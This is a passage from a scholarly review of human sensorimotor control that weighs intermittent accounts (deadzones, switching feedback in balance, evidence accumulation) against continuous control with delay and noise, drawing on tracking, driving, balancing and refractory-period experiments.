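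Wolpert and colleagues found a way to measure the deadzone without picking out separate corrections. Two men moved a stick with the wrist to keep a spot on a central target while a disturbance made of four frequencies pushed the spot away. The researchers added an artificial deadzone around the target. When the spot's true position was inside this zone, the screen showed it exactly on target; otherwise, the screen showed the true error. The size of the zone varied between trials, and the computer always recorded the true error.

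An artificial zone smaller than the person's own deadzone should make no difference, because it hides only errors that they would ignore anyway. A larger zone hides errors that they would have corrected, so their tracking should get worse. A plot of average error against the size of the artificial zone should therefore be flat at first and then rise, and the bend shows the size of the natural deadzone. The plots for both men fitted this pattern, as did those for a monkey that did a similar task. These are the estimated deadzones for the two men, measured on the screen to each side of the target:

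| Time for the disturbance to repeat (s) | First man (mm) | Second man (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (slow) | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 15 (medium) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 (fast) | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Eyesight does not explain these sizes, because when the first man sat five times as far from the screen, his deadzone grew by no more than half. A limit set by eyesight would have made it about five times as large. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that the deadzone arises between seeing and moving, and that people may set its size according to how hard the task seems. The second man had a larger deadzone than the first but made smaller errors, so ignoring small errors does not necessarily make tracking worse.

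Wolpert and colleagues argue that a refractory period alone could not produce the flat part of the plot. If people corrected every visible error as soon as they could, even a tiny artificial zone would hide some errors and delay their correction. This reasoning is sound, but the effect might be too small to notice. The average error at medium speed was about 9 millimetres, according to a formula the researchers fitted to their results. If errors followed a bell curve with that average, a 2 millimetre zone would hide them only about 14% of the time, and all the hidden errors would be small. Even without a natural deadzone, the average error would then rise very slowly at first and more steeply as the artificial zone grew. Wolpert and colleagues showed that a bent line fitted the data better than a straight one, but a bent line could also fit better if the true relationship were a gradual curve.

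The size of the average error also limits how much a deadzone can explain. With an average error of 9 millimetres and a deadzone of 2 millimetres, the error is outside the deadzone most of the time, so people must often pause while the error is large enough to correct. The size of the error when they start a correction also varies widely. A sharp deadzone would make most corrections start soon after the error left it, although reaction time would blur this pattern.

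Wolpert and colleagues do not say that the deadzone alone causes the pauses. A deadzone is a threshold, and a threshold alone cannot explain Vince's late second responses.

### Turning feedback off in balance

A standing body that leans forward and is not moving will fall further forward, but one that is already moving back will keep moving towards upright for a while without a correction. Bottaro, Asai, Nomura, Morasso and others based a theory of balance on this.

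The mathematics is simple for small tilts. Let *θ*₀ be the tilt of an inverted pendulum, *ω*₀ the speed at which the tilt is increasing, and *τ* the pendulum's time constant. If nobody controls the pendulum, its tilt after *t* seconds is

*θ*(*t*) = ½(*θ*₀ + *τω*₀)e^(*t*/*τ*) + ½(*θ*₀ − *τω*₀)e^(−*t*/*τ*).

The first term grows and the second shrinks. If the pendulum is moving towards upright at a speed of exactly *θ*₀/*τ*, the growing term is zero and the tilt dies away. For a pendulum that leans 1° forward and has a time constant of 1 second, the equation gives these results:

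| Speed towards upright (°/s) | Movement without control |
|---|---|
| 0 | Falls forward at once |
| 0.8 | Returns to 0.6° after 1.1 seconds, then falls forward |
| 1.0 | Keeps approaching upright, with 0.14° left after 2 seconds |
| 1.2 | Passes upright after 1.2 seconds, then falls backward |

The controller therefore has to act when the pendulum is moving away from upright, but can often wait when it is moving back. *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum* (Morasso, Nomura and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard rule. The controller turns feedback off when the combination of tilt and velocity is closer to the path that leads to upright than to the path that leads directly away from it. Otherwise feedback is on, and the controller pushes according to the tilt and velocity it sensed a short time earlier. The push only has to get the pendulum moving back at about the right speed,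 not bring it all the way upright.

The controller switches late because its information is out of date, so the pendulum never comes to rest but sways within limits. This rule works over a much wider range of settings than continuous feedback does. It can even keep a pendulum upright with feedback that would make it fall if applied continuously.

There is some support for the rule in people. Morasso, Cherif and Zenzeri (2020), in *State-space intermittent feedback stabilization of a dual balancing task*, note that during standing the muscles that correct balance work in pulses. They then asked 14 people to stand with their feet still while they balanced a one-metre stick, which pivoted on a bar that they held in both hands. The researchers compared the results with a simulation that used one switching controller for the body and another for the stick, with nothing to coordinate the two:

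| Measure | People (median) | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in body tilt, standing only | 0.23° | 0.25° |
| Variation in body tilt, with the stick | 1.18° | 1.31° |
| Extra forward lean with the stick | 0.90° | 1.42° |
| Variation in the stick's tilt | 1.57° | 1.52° |
| Main frequency of the stick's swing | 0.39 Hz | 0.41 Hz |
| Variation in hand position | 10.1 cm | 15.0 cm |

The simulation came close on most measures, but it exaggerated the forward lean and the hand movements by about half. The results suggest that two separate controllers could manage both tasks. The results are weaker evidence for the switching rule, because another kind of controller might produce similar sway.

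Experts can balance a stick only 32 centimetres long despite a sensory delay of about 230 milliseconds, but the standard rule fails at this task too. With the stick and cart that Morasso and colleagues simulated, a small tilt grows about sixfold in that time. Continuous feedback based on delayed position and velocity cannot keep such a stick up if the delay exceeds 180 milliseconds. The standard rule had worked in simulations with a 50 centimetre stick and a delay of 100 milliseconds, but with the shorter stick and longer delay it turns feedback off at the wrong moment. Morasso and colleagues therefore added prediction to the controller, which now estimates the present state from a short-term memory of recent signals, then uses a simplified internal model to decide when to turn feedback off. In simulations it could balance the short stick.

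This change brings the theory closer to the event-driven predictive model, but the theory's switching rule depends on the body's position and velocity rather than on a departure from a plan. Its controller also sends no commands between corrections, while the predictive model's controller sends planned ones.

*Intermittent control models of human standing* (Gawthrop, Loram and colleagues, 2014) simulated both ways of controlling a pendulum between corrections. Without noise, the predictive controller brought the pendulum to rest upright, while the switching controller kept it swinging in a repeating cycle. With noise, the two controllers produced very similar sway, so recordings of sway alone are unlikely to show which one people use.

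Muscle recordings are more informative. When people stand quietly, the muscles that cross the ankle are almost never all inactive at once. Gawthrop and colleagues say this effectively rules out a controller that sends no commands between corrections. But the switching theory may not require all the muscles to become inactive. Gawthrop and colleagues attribute some of the steady muscle force in standing to reflexes, which could continue while the slower voluntary feedback is off.

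More basically, the theory applies only to objects that can swing back by themselves. In a first-order tracking task, the dot stays where the person leaves it, so turning feedback off does not reduce the error. The rule may describe how people balance, but it does not explain the PRP, because nothing in it would delay the response to a second jump.

### Accumulating evidence

Psychologists often explain quick decisions as a gradual accumulation of evidence. A person judging which way some dots are moving, for example, gathers evidence from a noisy signal and responds when the total reaches a limit. People respond sooner when the signal is strong, and noise makes their response times vary even when the signal stays the same.

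In *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, Gustav Markkula and colleagues applied this idea to steering and tracking. They treat every adjustment as a decision of this kind. If *A* is the evidence so far and *ε* is the prediction error, then

d*A*/d*t* = *kε* + *ν*,

where *k* sets how quickly evidence builds up and *ν* is noise. When *A* reaches 1 or −1, the person makes an adjustment in the corresponding direction, and *A* goes back to zero. The size of the adjustment is proportional to *ε* at that moment. The person also predicts how the adjustment will reduce the error, and after that only departures from the prediction count as new evidence.

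In one of their simulations *k* was 20, so without noise an error of 1 started an adjustment after 50 milliseconds, and an error of 0.1 would start one after 500 milliseconds. With an error threshold of 0.5, the person would instead respond to the larger error at once and never to the smaller one.

### Accumulation in steering

Markkula and colleagues tested the theory with recordings from a driving simulator. Fifteen ordinary drivers kept to their lane on a straight rural road at about 97 kilometres an hour. Eight professional test drivers drove round a circle of packed snow as fast as they could without losing control. The researchers counted each peak in the steering wheel's turning speed as one adjustment lasting about 0.4 seconds. By this method, the drivers made 1.1 adjustments a second on the road and 2.0 on the snow.

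They then compared three models. One predicted how fast the driver was turning the wheel at every moment. The others predicted the size of each separate adjustment, either from the error that the driver could see or from the prediction error. These are the shares of the variation that each model explained:

| What the model predicts | Rural road | Snow circle |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous turning speed, from the visible error | 14% | 25% |
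| Size of each adjustment, from the visible error | 40% | 36% |
| Size of each adjustment, from the prediction error | 58% | 43% |

The separate-adjustment models explained significantly more than the continuous one. The further gain from using prediction errors was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

The advantage over the continuous steering model is less decisive than it looks, because that model had to predict both when and how far the driver turned the wheel. The other two models took the timing of the adjustments from the recording and predicted only their size. The long stretches in which drivers held the wheel still are better evidence of separate adjustments, at least for ordinary driving.

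To test the timing, Markkula and colleagues simulated 30 minutes of lane-keeping, the same amount they had recorded from drivers. In one simulation, adjustments came from accumulated evidence, and in the other, from a noisy threshold combined with a minimum interval. They then compared the sizes of the adjustments and the times between them with the drivers' data. The accumulation model fit better, with a misfit score of 451 against 593 for the threshold model, even though the threshold model had one more adjustable setting. The threshold model produced too many adjustments just after its minimum interval and did not reproduce the large adjustments that drivers sometimes made after a long pause.

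This supports accumulation over the particular threshold model tested, but it is weaker evidence against thresholds in general. The comparison used one set of steering gains for all the drivers and only one of the two tasks. The initial search covered minimum intervals only up to 200 milliseconds, well below the 350 and 500 milliseconds used in the event-driven simulations. Both models could also reproduce the drivers' tendency to make smaller adjustments after longer pauses. Markkula and colleagues call the case against thresholds preliminary.

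They also suggest that accumulation could explain refractory periods that vary with the task, because evidence has to build up again after each adjustment. But in their simple tracking model without noise, this does not delay a second response. Suppose the target jumps by 1 and returns 200 milliseconds later. The person takes 50 milliseconds to perceive the first jump, 50 to accumulate evidence and 100 to start moving, so RT1 is 200 milliseconds. When the target returns, the person has started the first adjustment and predicted its effect. The return is therefore a new error of the same size, and evidence of it takes the same time to accumulate, so RT2 is also 200 milliseconds. To reproduce Vince's results, the model would need an extra mechanism, such as slower accumulation after each adjustment.

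### Accumulation in pendulum balancing

Zgonnikov and Markkula (2019), in *Evidence accumulation account of human operators' decisions in intermittent control*, looked at how far people let a pendulum tilt before they act. The data came from an earlier experiment in which people used a computer mouse to balance a virtual pendulum on a cart. People most often acted at very small tilts, but they sometimes ignored much larger ones. If they had acted whenever the tilt reached a fixed threshold, the tilts at which they acted would have clustered around one value.

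Zgonnikov and Markkula simulated a person who accumulates evidence at a rate proportional to the pendulum's tilt as it falls. No values they chose for the noise and the decision limit made the results match people's behaviour when every simulated fall started from the same tilt. The results matched well over a range of values when they took the starting tilts from the human recordings.

This makes a single fixed threshold implausible for that task, but only modestly supports accumulation. The starting tilts were distributed much like the tilts at which people acted, but with a narrower spread, so some of the match came from the human data. A stricter test would give the same starting tilts to a model with a noisy threshold, or to one that acts at random moments, and check whether either matches the human data as well. Zgonnikov had earlier reproduced the human pattern with a different model,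 in which noise pushes a person from a passive state into an active one.

### Corrections timed by the ground

A correction can also start with a physical event. In *Lambda-Hold Control*, Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated human body with 90 muscles to sprint. The controller set a threshold length for each muscle, beyond which a simulated stretch reflex made the muscle contract. It held these thresholds constant until its next decision, while the reflexes continued to respond to the muscles' movements.

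The controller chose new thresholds whenever the vertical force under either foot crossed 5% of body weight, which happens when a foot lands or leaves the ground. It also chose new ones about halfway between each event and the next, and never kept the same thresholds for longer than 150 milliseconds. This gave eight decisions per gait cycle. When Lee and colleagues used fixed intervals instead, stride duration tended to settle at a multiple of the interval. With the ground-force trigger, the body could settle into a stride that made it faster.

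The simulated body reached 4.7 metres a second and moved in a broadly human way, so infrequent decisions can be enough for fast, coordinated movement if reflexes work between them. The reflexes contributed more to this result than holding commands did. A controller without reflexes that set muscle excitation directly and held it for the same intervals learned about ten times better than one that updated every 10 milliseconds, but more than ten times worse than the version with reflexes.

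The simulation does not show that people time their corrections in this way. Lee and colleagues say that it updates at shorter intervals than researchers have estimated in people, and that the trigger is specific to tasks such as running. They suggest prediction error as a possible trigger for other tasks. With its limit of 150 milliseconds, the simulation also cannot show whether a runner could manage with a refractory period of 300 milliseconds or more.

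### Experiments that could separate the accounts

People may combine several of these mechanisms, and may use different ones for steering and standing, so the table compares the mechanisms one at a time. In the table, "fast clock" means a clock with steps of up to 200 milliseconds, "event-driven" means the predictive model with a minimum interval of at least 350 milliseconds, and "switching" means the rule for turning feedback off while balancing.

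| Accounts | Test | Result under the first account | Result under the second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast clock and deadzone | Slow the target down | Corrections stay as frequent | Corrections become less frequent |
| Fast clock and switching | Push a leaning body back towards upright | Corrections continue at the same rate | Corrections stop until the body moves away again |
| Fast clock and accumulation | Make a steady error smaller | The wait before a correction stays the same | The wait gets longer |
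| Deadzone and switching | Compare equal, large tilts while the body moves towards and away from upright | Corrections in both cases | Corrections only when the body moves away |
| Deadzone and accumulation | Show a very small error for a long time | The person never corrects it | The person eventually corrects it |
| Switching and accumulation | Make a body return to upright more slowly than the person expects | No correction during the return | A correction once enough evidence builds up |
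| Event-driven and fast clock | Make the target jump twice, 300 ms apart | The second response is late | The second response is on time |
| Event-driven and deadzone | Make a second, large jump 200 ms after the first | The second response is late | The second response is on time |
| Event-driven and switching | Measure voluntary commands while the body returns to upright | Commands follow the plan | Commands stop |
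| Event-driven and accumulation | Vary the size of a second jump that comes during the minimum interval | The response waits for the interval to end, whatever the size | Larger jumps get faster responses |

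## The case for continuous control with delay and noise

Many researchers doubt that people control a process through separate corrections. Loram and colleagues, who argue for intermittent control, acknowledge that continuous control is the dominant explanation of human movement. The strongest form of this view includes an observer and a predictor, as in the event-driven model, but no hold and no minimum interval. The person uses feedback at every moment, but the feedback is late and noisy, and the muscles add more noise.

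Such a controller needs few settings. Its gains follow from a rule for balancing error against effort, and the observer's settings follow from how noisy the senses are compared with the movement. Defenders of continuous control argue that delay and noise are enough to make the controller's output look like a series of separate corrections.

### Pulses from delay and noise

When people track a slowly moving target, their speed rises and falls two or three times a second. Researchers call these pulses submovements, and supporters of intermittent control have often interpreted each one as a correction. Susilaradeya, Xu and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation in *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency*.

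Suppose that noise in the muscles moves the hand 1 millimetre too far forward, and the person cancels this error 300 milliseconds later. The record shows a pulse forward and a pulse back, but only the second corrects an error, so counting every pulse as a correction gives too high a total.

Real noise never stops, so errors and corrections overlap. If *n*(*t*) is the movement that noise alone would cause and *τ* is the total delay, the resulting movement is

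*x*(*t*) = *n*(*t*) − *n*(*t* − *τ*).

At frequency *f*, the correction multiplies the size of the noise by 2|sin(π*fτ*)|. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a slow drift at 0.2 Hz shrinks to 37% of its size. At 1.7 Hz the correction comes half a cycle late, when the error has changed sign, so it doubles the error. At 3.3 Hz it comes a whole cycle late and cancels the error. Engineers call this a comb filter, because its peaks are evenly spaced like the teeth of a comb. The peaks lie at

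*f* = *N*/(2*τ*), where *N* = 1, 3, 5 and so on.

Noise with no rhythm of its own therefore produces movement with a rhythm of about 1.7 Hz, without a clock or any separate decisions.

### Adding delay to the screen

If this explanation is right, a longer delay should slow the rhythm by a predictable amount. Susilaradeya and colleagues asked eight people to press on two force sensors with their index fingers to keep a cursor on a target that circled once every five seconds. The cursor responded to the fingers either at once or after an added delay of 100 to 400 milliseconds. The table compares the main rhythm of people's movements with the formula's predictions, assuming that people have a delay of 300 milliseconds of their own:

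| Added delay (ms) | Total delay (ms) | Predicted main peak (Hz) | Measured main peak (Hz) | Predicted second peak (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.7 | About 2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.3 | About 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 500 | 1.0 | About 1 | 3.0 |

Each added millisecond of delay should lengthen the main cycle by 2 milliseconds, according to the formula. The measured increase was 1.89 milliseconds, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.69 to 2.09. A second peak also appeared with added delay, at about three times the frequency of the first. Its cycle lengthened by 0.59 milliseconds for each added millisecond of delay, slightly less than the predicted 0.67.

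In a second experiment, the researchers made the cursor speed up and slow down at a steady frequency of 1 to 5 Hz. Without added delay, people who tried to cancel a 2 Hz disturbance made it larger. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, they reduced it but made disturbances at 1 and 3 Hz larger. The formula predicts this odd benefit because a total delay of 500 milliseconds is one full cycle at 2 Hz.

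These results are strong evidence against a clock in the brain that sets the rhythm regardless of feedback, but weaker evidence against intermittent control in general. Suppose a person waits to see the effect of each correction before making the next, and each correction overshoots. A full cycle then contains one correction in each direction, so adding 100 milliseconds to each wait adds 200 milliseconds to the cycle. Such an evenly alternating pattern also has peaks at one, three and five times its basic frequency.

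*The impact of varying cursor latency on visuomotor tracking* (2026) cites the same experiments as a sign of intermittent control. It accepts that late corrections can add to new errors, but argues that people use an intermittent strategy, correcting less often when the delay is longer. It also gives the main peak with an added 200 milliseconds as 1.4 Hz, but that is the original figure for 100 milliseconds. The disagreement is partly about the word "intermittent", which can describe movement that comes in pulses or a controller that uses feedback only at separate moments. Movement in pulses does not imply that kind of controller.

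### Predicting the effect of a correction

The simple formula assumes that a person corrects each error once. This is difficult with a delay, because the screen still shows the error after the person has responded. If someone sees an error of 10 millimetres and immediately commands a full correction, they will still see 10 millimetres for the rest of the delay. A controller that ignored its own recent commands would keep adding corrections and overshoot badly. Craik's operator avoids this by waiting to see the result. A continuous controller can avoid it by predicting the effect of each command and subtracting that effect from the error on the screen. Engineers call this a Smith predictor.

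Susilaradeya and colleagues found signs that people learn such a prediction within a 20-second trial. They inferred how strongly people responded to errors early, midway and late in each trial, first assuming simple feedback and then a Smith predictor. The estimates that assumed simple feedback grew further apart between trials with and without added delay as the trial went on. Those that assumed a Smith predictor grew more alike, as they should if people keep the same basic controller and adjust only its prediction to the new delay. The cursor also lagged less behind the target by the end of the trial. These results support prediction, although the calculation assumes continuous control.

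### A filter instead of a clock

People also responded less strongly to fast disturbances than to slow ones, whether or not the cursor had an added delay. The same researchers found that people could vary their finger force at up to 5 Hz in time with a metronome, so weak muscles do not explain the difference.

Susilaradeya and colleagues explain the weak responses with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new observation by its reliability. Real objects seldom change speed abruptly, so the filter treats rapid changes on the screen mostly as visual noise. The researchers chose a noise ratio that put the filter's limit at about 2.5 Hz. With only this setting fitted to the data, the model reproduced the strength and delay of people's responses at each frequency and the pattern of their tracking errors.

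The filter can also explain why the measured peaks differed slightly from the simple formula's predictions. It shortens the person's own delay at low frequencies, where movement is easier to predict. The researchers calculated this delay separately for each peak and found that it increased with frequency (correlation 0.78).

Recordings from two monkeys fit a filter better than a clock that triggers each submovement. The monkeys moved a cursor by twisting the wrist against a sensor, with added delays of up to 600 milliseconds. The delays made their submovements less frequent, much as they did in people, but the electrical rhythm in the motor cortex stayed at about 2 to 3 Hz. If each cycle of that rhythm had triggered a submovement, the rhythm would have slowed too. The cortex also produced similar cycles under sedation, when the monkeys were not moving.

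A continuous filter with its own natural frequency would behave this way. The noise setting partly determined the model's cortical rhythm, so the match between that rhythm and the 2 to 3 Hz rhythm is not independent evidence. The finding that the rhythm did not change with the delay is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on the noise setting.

### Treating the remnant as noise

Defenders of continuous control attribute the remnant, the part of the output that a linear model does not explain, to noise in the senses and muscles. The feedback loop strengthens this noise at some frequencies and weakens it at others. Both irregular and rhythmic output are therefore poor evidence of separate decisions.

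A continuous controller can even produce bursts and pauses. Asai, Tateyama and Nomura (2013), in *Learning an Intermittent Control Strategy for Postural Balancing*, describe models in which muscle noise grows with the size of the command. If the controller is close to the point of losing control of the object, the noise can repeatedly push it past that point and back. The object then alternates between calm and disturbed periods, although the controller acts throughout.

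This approach can explain anything if researchers may choose the strength of the noise separately at every frequency. The explanation is more convincing when they can measure the noise independently. Susilaradeya and colleagues needed to explain why submovements grow when the target moves faster, since even a fast target in their task circled at a much lower frequency than the submovements. They proposed that noise grows with the rate at which force changes. In support of this, people's force was most variable while they were changing it, and was also more variable when they followed a faster metronome.

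The same assumption helps explain why people corrected less than the full error even when the error changed slowly. If rapid changes of force add noise, a controller that penalizes such changes will undercorrect by design. This explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the basic model.

Susilaradeya and colleagues object that models with a refractory period between submovements lack a theoretical justification for it. Supporters of intermittent control do offer one, that a person needs time to choose an action, but they have not shown that people must ignore feedback while choosing. If noise and delay already explain a particular record, there is no reason to add a refractory period.

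### Irregular movements without vision

Submovements that depend on visual delay should disappear when people cannot see the result of their movements. Joseph Doeringer noted in his thesis, *An investigation into the discrete nature of human arm movements*, that people move irregularly when they point, track or trace curves by eye, and asked whether they still do so outside visual tasks. In 1998 he and his supervisor, Neville Hogan, reported that elbow movements planned in advance remained irregular without visual feedback.

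This rules out visual correction, continuous or intermittent, as the only source of irregular movement. It does not show that the brain assembles a movement from separate pieces. Doeringer and Hogan considered that possibility, but also suggested that noise might disturb an otherwise smooth movement.

Feedback through the sense of limb position could also contribute. Craik found that people could adjust a movement by feel in about 150 milliseconds. With that delay, the comb formula gives a main peak at 3.3 Hz, compared with 1.7 Hz for a visual delay of 300 milliseconds. Researchers could therefore test this explanation by checking whether the rhythm speeds up without vision, or slows down when they interfere with the sense of position.

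The evidence on vision is also mixed. Susilaradeya and colleagues cite other work in which submovements often disappeared without vision. The simplest reading is that visual feedback causes much of the rhythm in tracking, but irregular movement has more than one source.

### Responses to a moving platform

The best-known defence of continuous control in balance research is van der Kooij and de Vlugt's *Postural responses evoked by platform pertubations are dominated by continuous feedback* (2007). They studied how people respond when the platform they stand on moves, and concluded that continuous feedback accounts for most of the response. According to van de Kamp and colleagues, they also argued that intermittent control could not explain the response.

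A continuous model that predicts most of a person's sway is useful, but the share it explains depends on how far the platform moves. Suppose the platform causes sway with a variance of 9 units, and the person's own irregular sway adds 1. A perfect linear model of the response to the platform explains 90% of the total variance. If the platform moves half as far, its contribution falls to 2.25 units and the same model explains only 69%, although the person controls their balance in the same way.

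Even if a continuous model predicts a high share of the sway, control may still be intermittent, because continuous and intermittent controllers respond almost identically to slow disturbances. A high share shows only that predicting most of the sway does not require intermittent control.

Cherif, Zenzeri and Loram point out in *What is the contribution of voluntary and reflex processes to sensorimotor control* that continuous models of balance have represented long-latency reflexes, which are slower than the simplest spinal reflexes but faster than voluntary responses. Researchers had not measured the contribution of slower processes with a variable delay. Continuous feedback could therefore dominate the response to a sudden push even if voluntary control is intermittent.

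Continuous models remain attractive because they can explain complicated responses simply. *Center of mass states render multi-joint torques throughout standing balance recovery* (Jakubowski, 2024) models the turning forces that people produce at the hip, knee and ankle when something disturbs their balance. In the model, the same signals about the movement of the body's centre of mass drive the responses at all three joints. The model divides each response into feedforward and feedback parts according to their delays. The proportions of these parts differed between joints, probably because the muscles and tendons differ. This suggests that delayed signals about the whole body can coordinate several joints, but the study does not test whether the voluntary part of the response is continuous.

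### Two ways to balance the same pendulum

People may not all balance in the same way. Asai and colleagues asked 11 young men to balance a simulated pendulum with the dimensions of a human body. The men stood upright and watched a bar that showed the pendulum's tilt. Electrodes recorded the activity of two opposing ankle muscles, and a computer turned it into forces that pulled the pendulum forward or back.

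Nine of the men learned to keep the pendulum up for 60 seconds in at least three trials. Three of them kept one or other muscle active most of the time, which Asai and colleagues call a continuous strategy. The other six left long gaps in which neither muscle was strongly active. Four of these six relied mainly on one muscle and kept the pendulum leaning to one side, while two used both muscles and let it swing to either side. These are the averages for successful trials:

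| Measure | Continuous (3 men) | Intermittent, one side (4 men) | Intermittent, both sides (2 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with both muscles inactive | 19% | 41% | 57% |
| Time the pendulum moved nearly as if uncontrolled | 22% | 42% | 47% |
| Pauses that began with the pendulum on a path back towards upright | 26% | 76% | 50% |
| Mechanical power used | 1.28 W | 0.22 W | 0.47 W |

The intermittent strategies used much less power. They also improved with practice in a way that fits the switching theory of balance, in which a person stops pushing when the pendulum is already returning to upright. In the first five trials, only 30% of pauses in the one-sided group and 15% in the two-sided group began while the pendulum was returning.

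The continuous strategy also worked. The three men who used it responded to the pendulum's tilt with average delays of 240 to 430 milliseconds, which did not shrink consistently with practice. Asai and colleagues suggest that the men may have tuned the strength of their responses carefully or used the pendulum's acceleration, which makes continuous control with a delay easier.

However, the labels describe muscle activity, not how people used feedback. Asai and colleagues compare the continuous strategy to bang-bang control, in which a controller switches between opposite commands. These men often switched muscles as the pendulum passed upright. Their muscles were active most of the time, but they could still have made a separate decision each time they changed direction. Conversely, a person who watched the pendulum continuously but ignored small errors could show long pauses in muscle activity.

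The measurement also affects how continuous the muscle activity looks. The researchers smoothed the recordings with a 2 Hz filter, which would hide many short gaps, and counted activity below a moving threshold as inactive even if it was not zero. The pendulum also moved freely for longer in the intermittent groups, which is a useful check on the muscle recordings. The experiment is therefore good evidence for two patterns of muscle activity, but only suggestive evidence that some people use feedback continuously and others do not. Asai and colleagues did not test the men again on another day, so it is also unclear whether the strategies lasted.

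A later simulation, *A Cortico-Basal Ganglia-Thalamic Network Model Linking Intermittent Postural Control*, compares the two strategies in a model of the brain circuits that select actions. In the intermittent version, the pendulum drifted back towards upright during pauses in control, and the power of its slow sway was roughly inversely proportional to frequency, which the paper treats as a hallmark of intermittent control. The men in the 2013 experiment showed a similar difference. In the two intermittent groups, the power of slow sway fell by about half or more each time the frequency doubled, while in the continuous group it fell by only about a quarter.

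This makes the simple continuous strategy a poor model of the slow drift in natural standing. But the comparison is between particular controllers, and the researchers forced the continuous one in the simulation to act almost constantly. A continuous controller operating close to the edge of stability might produce different sway.

### A delay that depends on spacing

Continuous models have the most difficulty explaining responses to paired jumps that reverse direction. Van de Kamp and colleagues found that the second response was delayed more as the gap between the jumps shortened, even when people had to control a moving object without a break.

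The model that explains submovements with so few assumptions cannot produce this result. It is linear and its settings are fixed, so its response to the second jump starts after the same delay whatever the gap, even though its filter delays some frequencies more than others. Noise can shift the timing of individual responses but cannot make the average delay depend on the gap.

Learning does not easily explain the slower response to the second of two jumps either. People in the tracking experiments took several seconds to adjust to a new delay, while the second jump can come a fraction of a second after the first. A continuous model could instead assume that the delay lengthens briefly after each jump, but this would have much the same effect as a refractory period and would need independent support. The human experiments on submovements cannot provide that support, because their target moved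 smoothly around a predictable circle and never jumped.

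## Whether people are refractory during sustained control

Vince's participants had little to do between steps, so her results could not show whether people are also refractory while they steer or balance continuously. Van de Kamp and colleagues tested this by showing pairs of target jumps to people who were controlling different kinds of object with a joystick. People could rest after each response with the zero-order object, but each jump interrupted ongoing control of the first- and second-order objects.

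The researchers tried to make control as continuous as possible. The thirteen participants, aged 22 to 34, held the stick throughout and were told only to respond to each jump as quickly and accurately as they could. Researchers often tell participants in two-task experiments to finish one response before starting another, but these participants got no such instruction, so the instructions are unlikely to have caused any delay.

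The target made four pairs of jumps at each of eight intervals. Two of the four possible patterns were reversals, so if the researchers spread the patterns evenly, each person saw only two reversals at each interval. The group averages are therefore much more reliable than those for any one person.

### Recovering reaction times from a moving hand

Van de Kamp and colleagues timed the responses by shifting the target's jumps, a method from *Identification of intermittent control in man and machine*.

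The linear model in this method is an autoregressive moving average (ARMA) model. It calculates the stick's position at each moment as a weighted sum of the recent positions of the stick and the target. The weights stay the same for the whole record, so the model describes one typical response to a jump, including any push that brakes the object. The model has no built-in delay.

The researchers first move all the jumps later by the same amount, as a fixed delay would, and then move each jump separately, keeping the changes that improve the fit. Suppose the target jumps at 0 milliseconds and returns at 250. If the model fits best with these jumps at 230 and 630 milliseconds, RT1 is 230 milliseconds and RT2 is 380.

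The method assumes that every response has the same shape. If a person starts to respond to the second jump on time, but more gently than usual, the model may fit better with a later jump, and the analysis will then show a false delay. Gawthrop and colleagues' simulations do not rule this out, because the one continuous and two intermittent controllers they used all respond to equal errors with equal strength.

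### Late responses to reversals

These results are for pairs in which the target jumped one way and then back. "Marginally stable" describes a second-order object that behaves like a mass without gravity, so it drifts but does not fall. The greatest delay is an estimate for an interval of zero.

| Object | Average RT1 (ms) | Average RT2 (ms) | Longest interval with a late RT2 (ms) | Next interval tested (ms) | Greatest delay in RT2 (ms) |
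|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero order | 176 | 233 | 250 | 300 | 157 |
| First order | 230 | 308 | 350 | 500 | 204 |
| Second order, marginally stable | 287 | 386 | 550 | 650 | 256 |
| Second order, unstable | 272 | 395 | 550 | 650 | 263 |

RT1 did not depend significantly on the interval for any of the objects, while RT2 rose as the interval shortened. RT2 also varied more. Averaged over all objects and both directions, the middle 90% of reaction times spanned 260 milliseconds for first responses and 443 for second ones. A fixed delay with steady noise would give both responses the same average and spread.

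The delay lasted too long for a simple response-selection bottleneck to explain, because such a bottleneck would leave a person free to select the next response before the first movement starts. With the second-order objects, people began responding to the first jump after about 280 milliseconds on average, but they were still late in responding to a reversal that came 550 milliseconds after that jump. A bottleneck could explain this only if people went on selecting parts of the first response, such as the braking push, after the movement had begun. Craik's account, in which planning waits for the result of the last action, fits the timing better.

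### Two estimates of the refractory duration

Under the simple refractory rule, the greatest delay and the longest interval with a late response should be equal. In the data, they differ by about 90 milliseconds for the zero-order object and nearly 300 for the second-order ones.

Van de Kamp and colleagues treat their figure for the greatest delay as a lower estimate. They drew a straight line through the late values of RT2, extended it to an interval of zero between the jumps, and subtracted the average RT1. Trials in which the person did not have to wait, or responded to both jumps together, make this line flatter and the estimate smaller.

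They treat the longest interval with a late response as an upper estimate. If the refractory period varies from trial to trial, the average RT2 stays late until the interval exceeds the longest refractory periods, so this measure overstates the typical one. But the true upper limit could still be higher than the estimate, because an experiment with few trials can miss a small delay at a longer interval.

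The second-order results show this problem. Van de Kamp and colleagues give the average of RT1 and RT2 together at each interval. If RT1 stayed at its overall average, RT2 must have been roughly as follows:

| Interval (ms) | RT2, marginally stable (ms) | RT2, unstable (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 450 | 450 |
| 250 | 510 | 570 |
| 350 | 450 | 440 |
| 450 | 430 | 340 |
| 550 | 350 | 450 |
| 650 | 410 | 370 |
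| 1,500 | 260 | 280 |
| 4,000 | 230 | 250 |

At 650 milliseconds, people still seem to have responded about 100 milliseconds late, although the difference between RT1 and RT2 was not significant. With the unstable object, RT2 was also shorter at 450 milliseconds than at 550, whereas a steadily shrinking wait would have made it longer. The 550-millisecond figure is therefore the limit of what the experiment could detect, and the delay may have lasted longer. The ranges that van de Kamp and colleagues give in their conclusion represent the evidence better than the single figures do. They are 150–300 milliseconds for the zero-order object, 200–500 for the first-order one and 250–650 for the second-order ones.

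### Slopes shallower than the single-channel prediction

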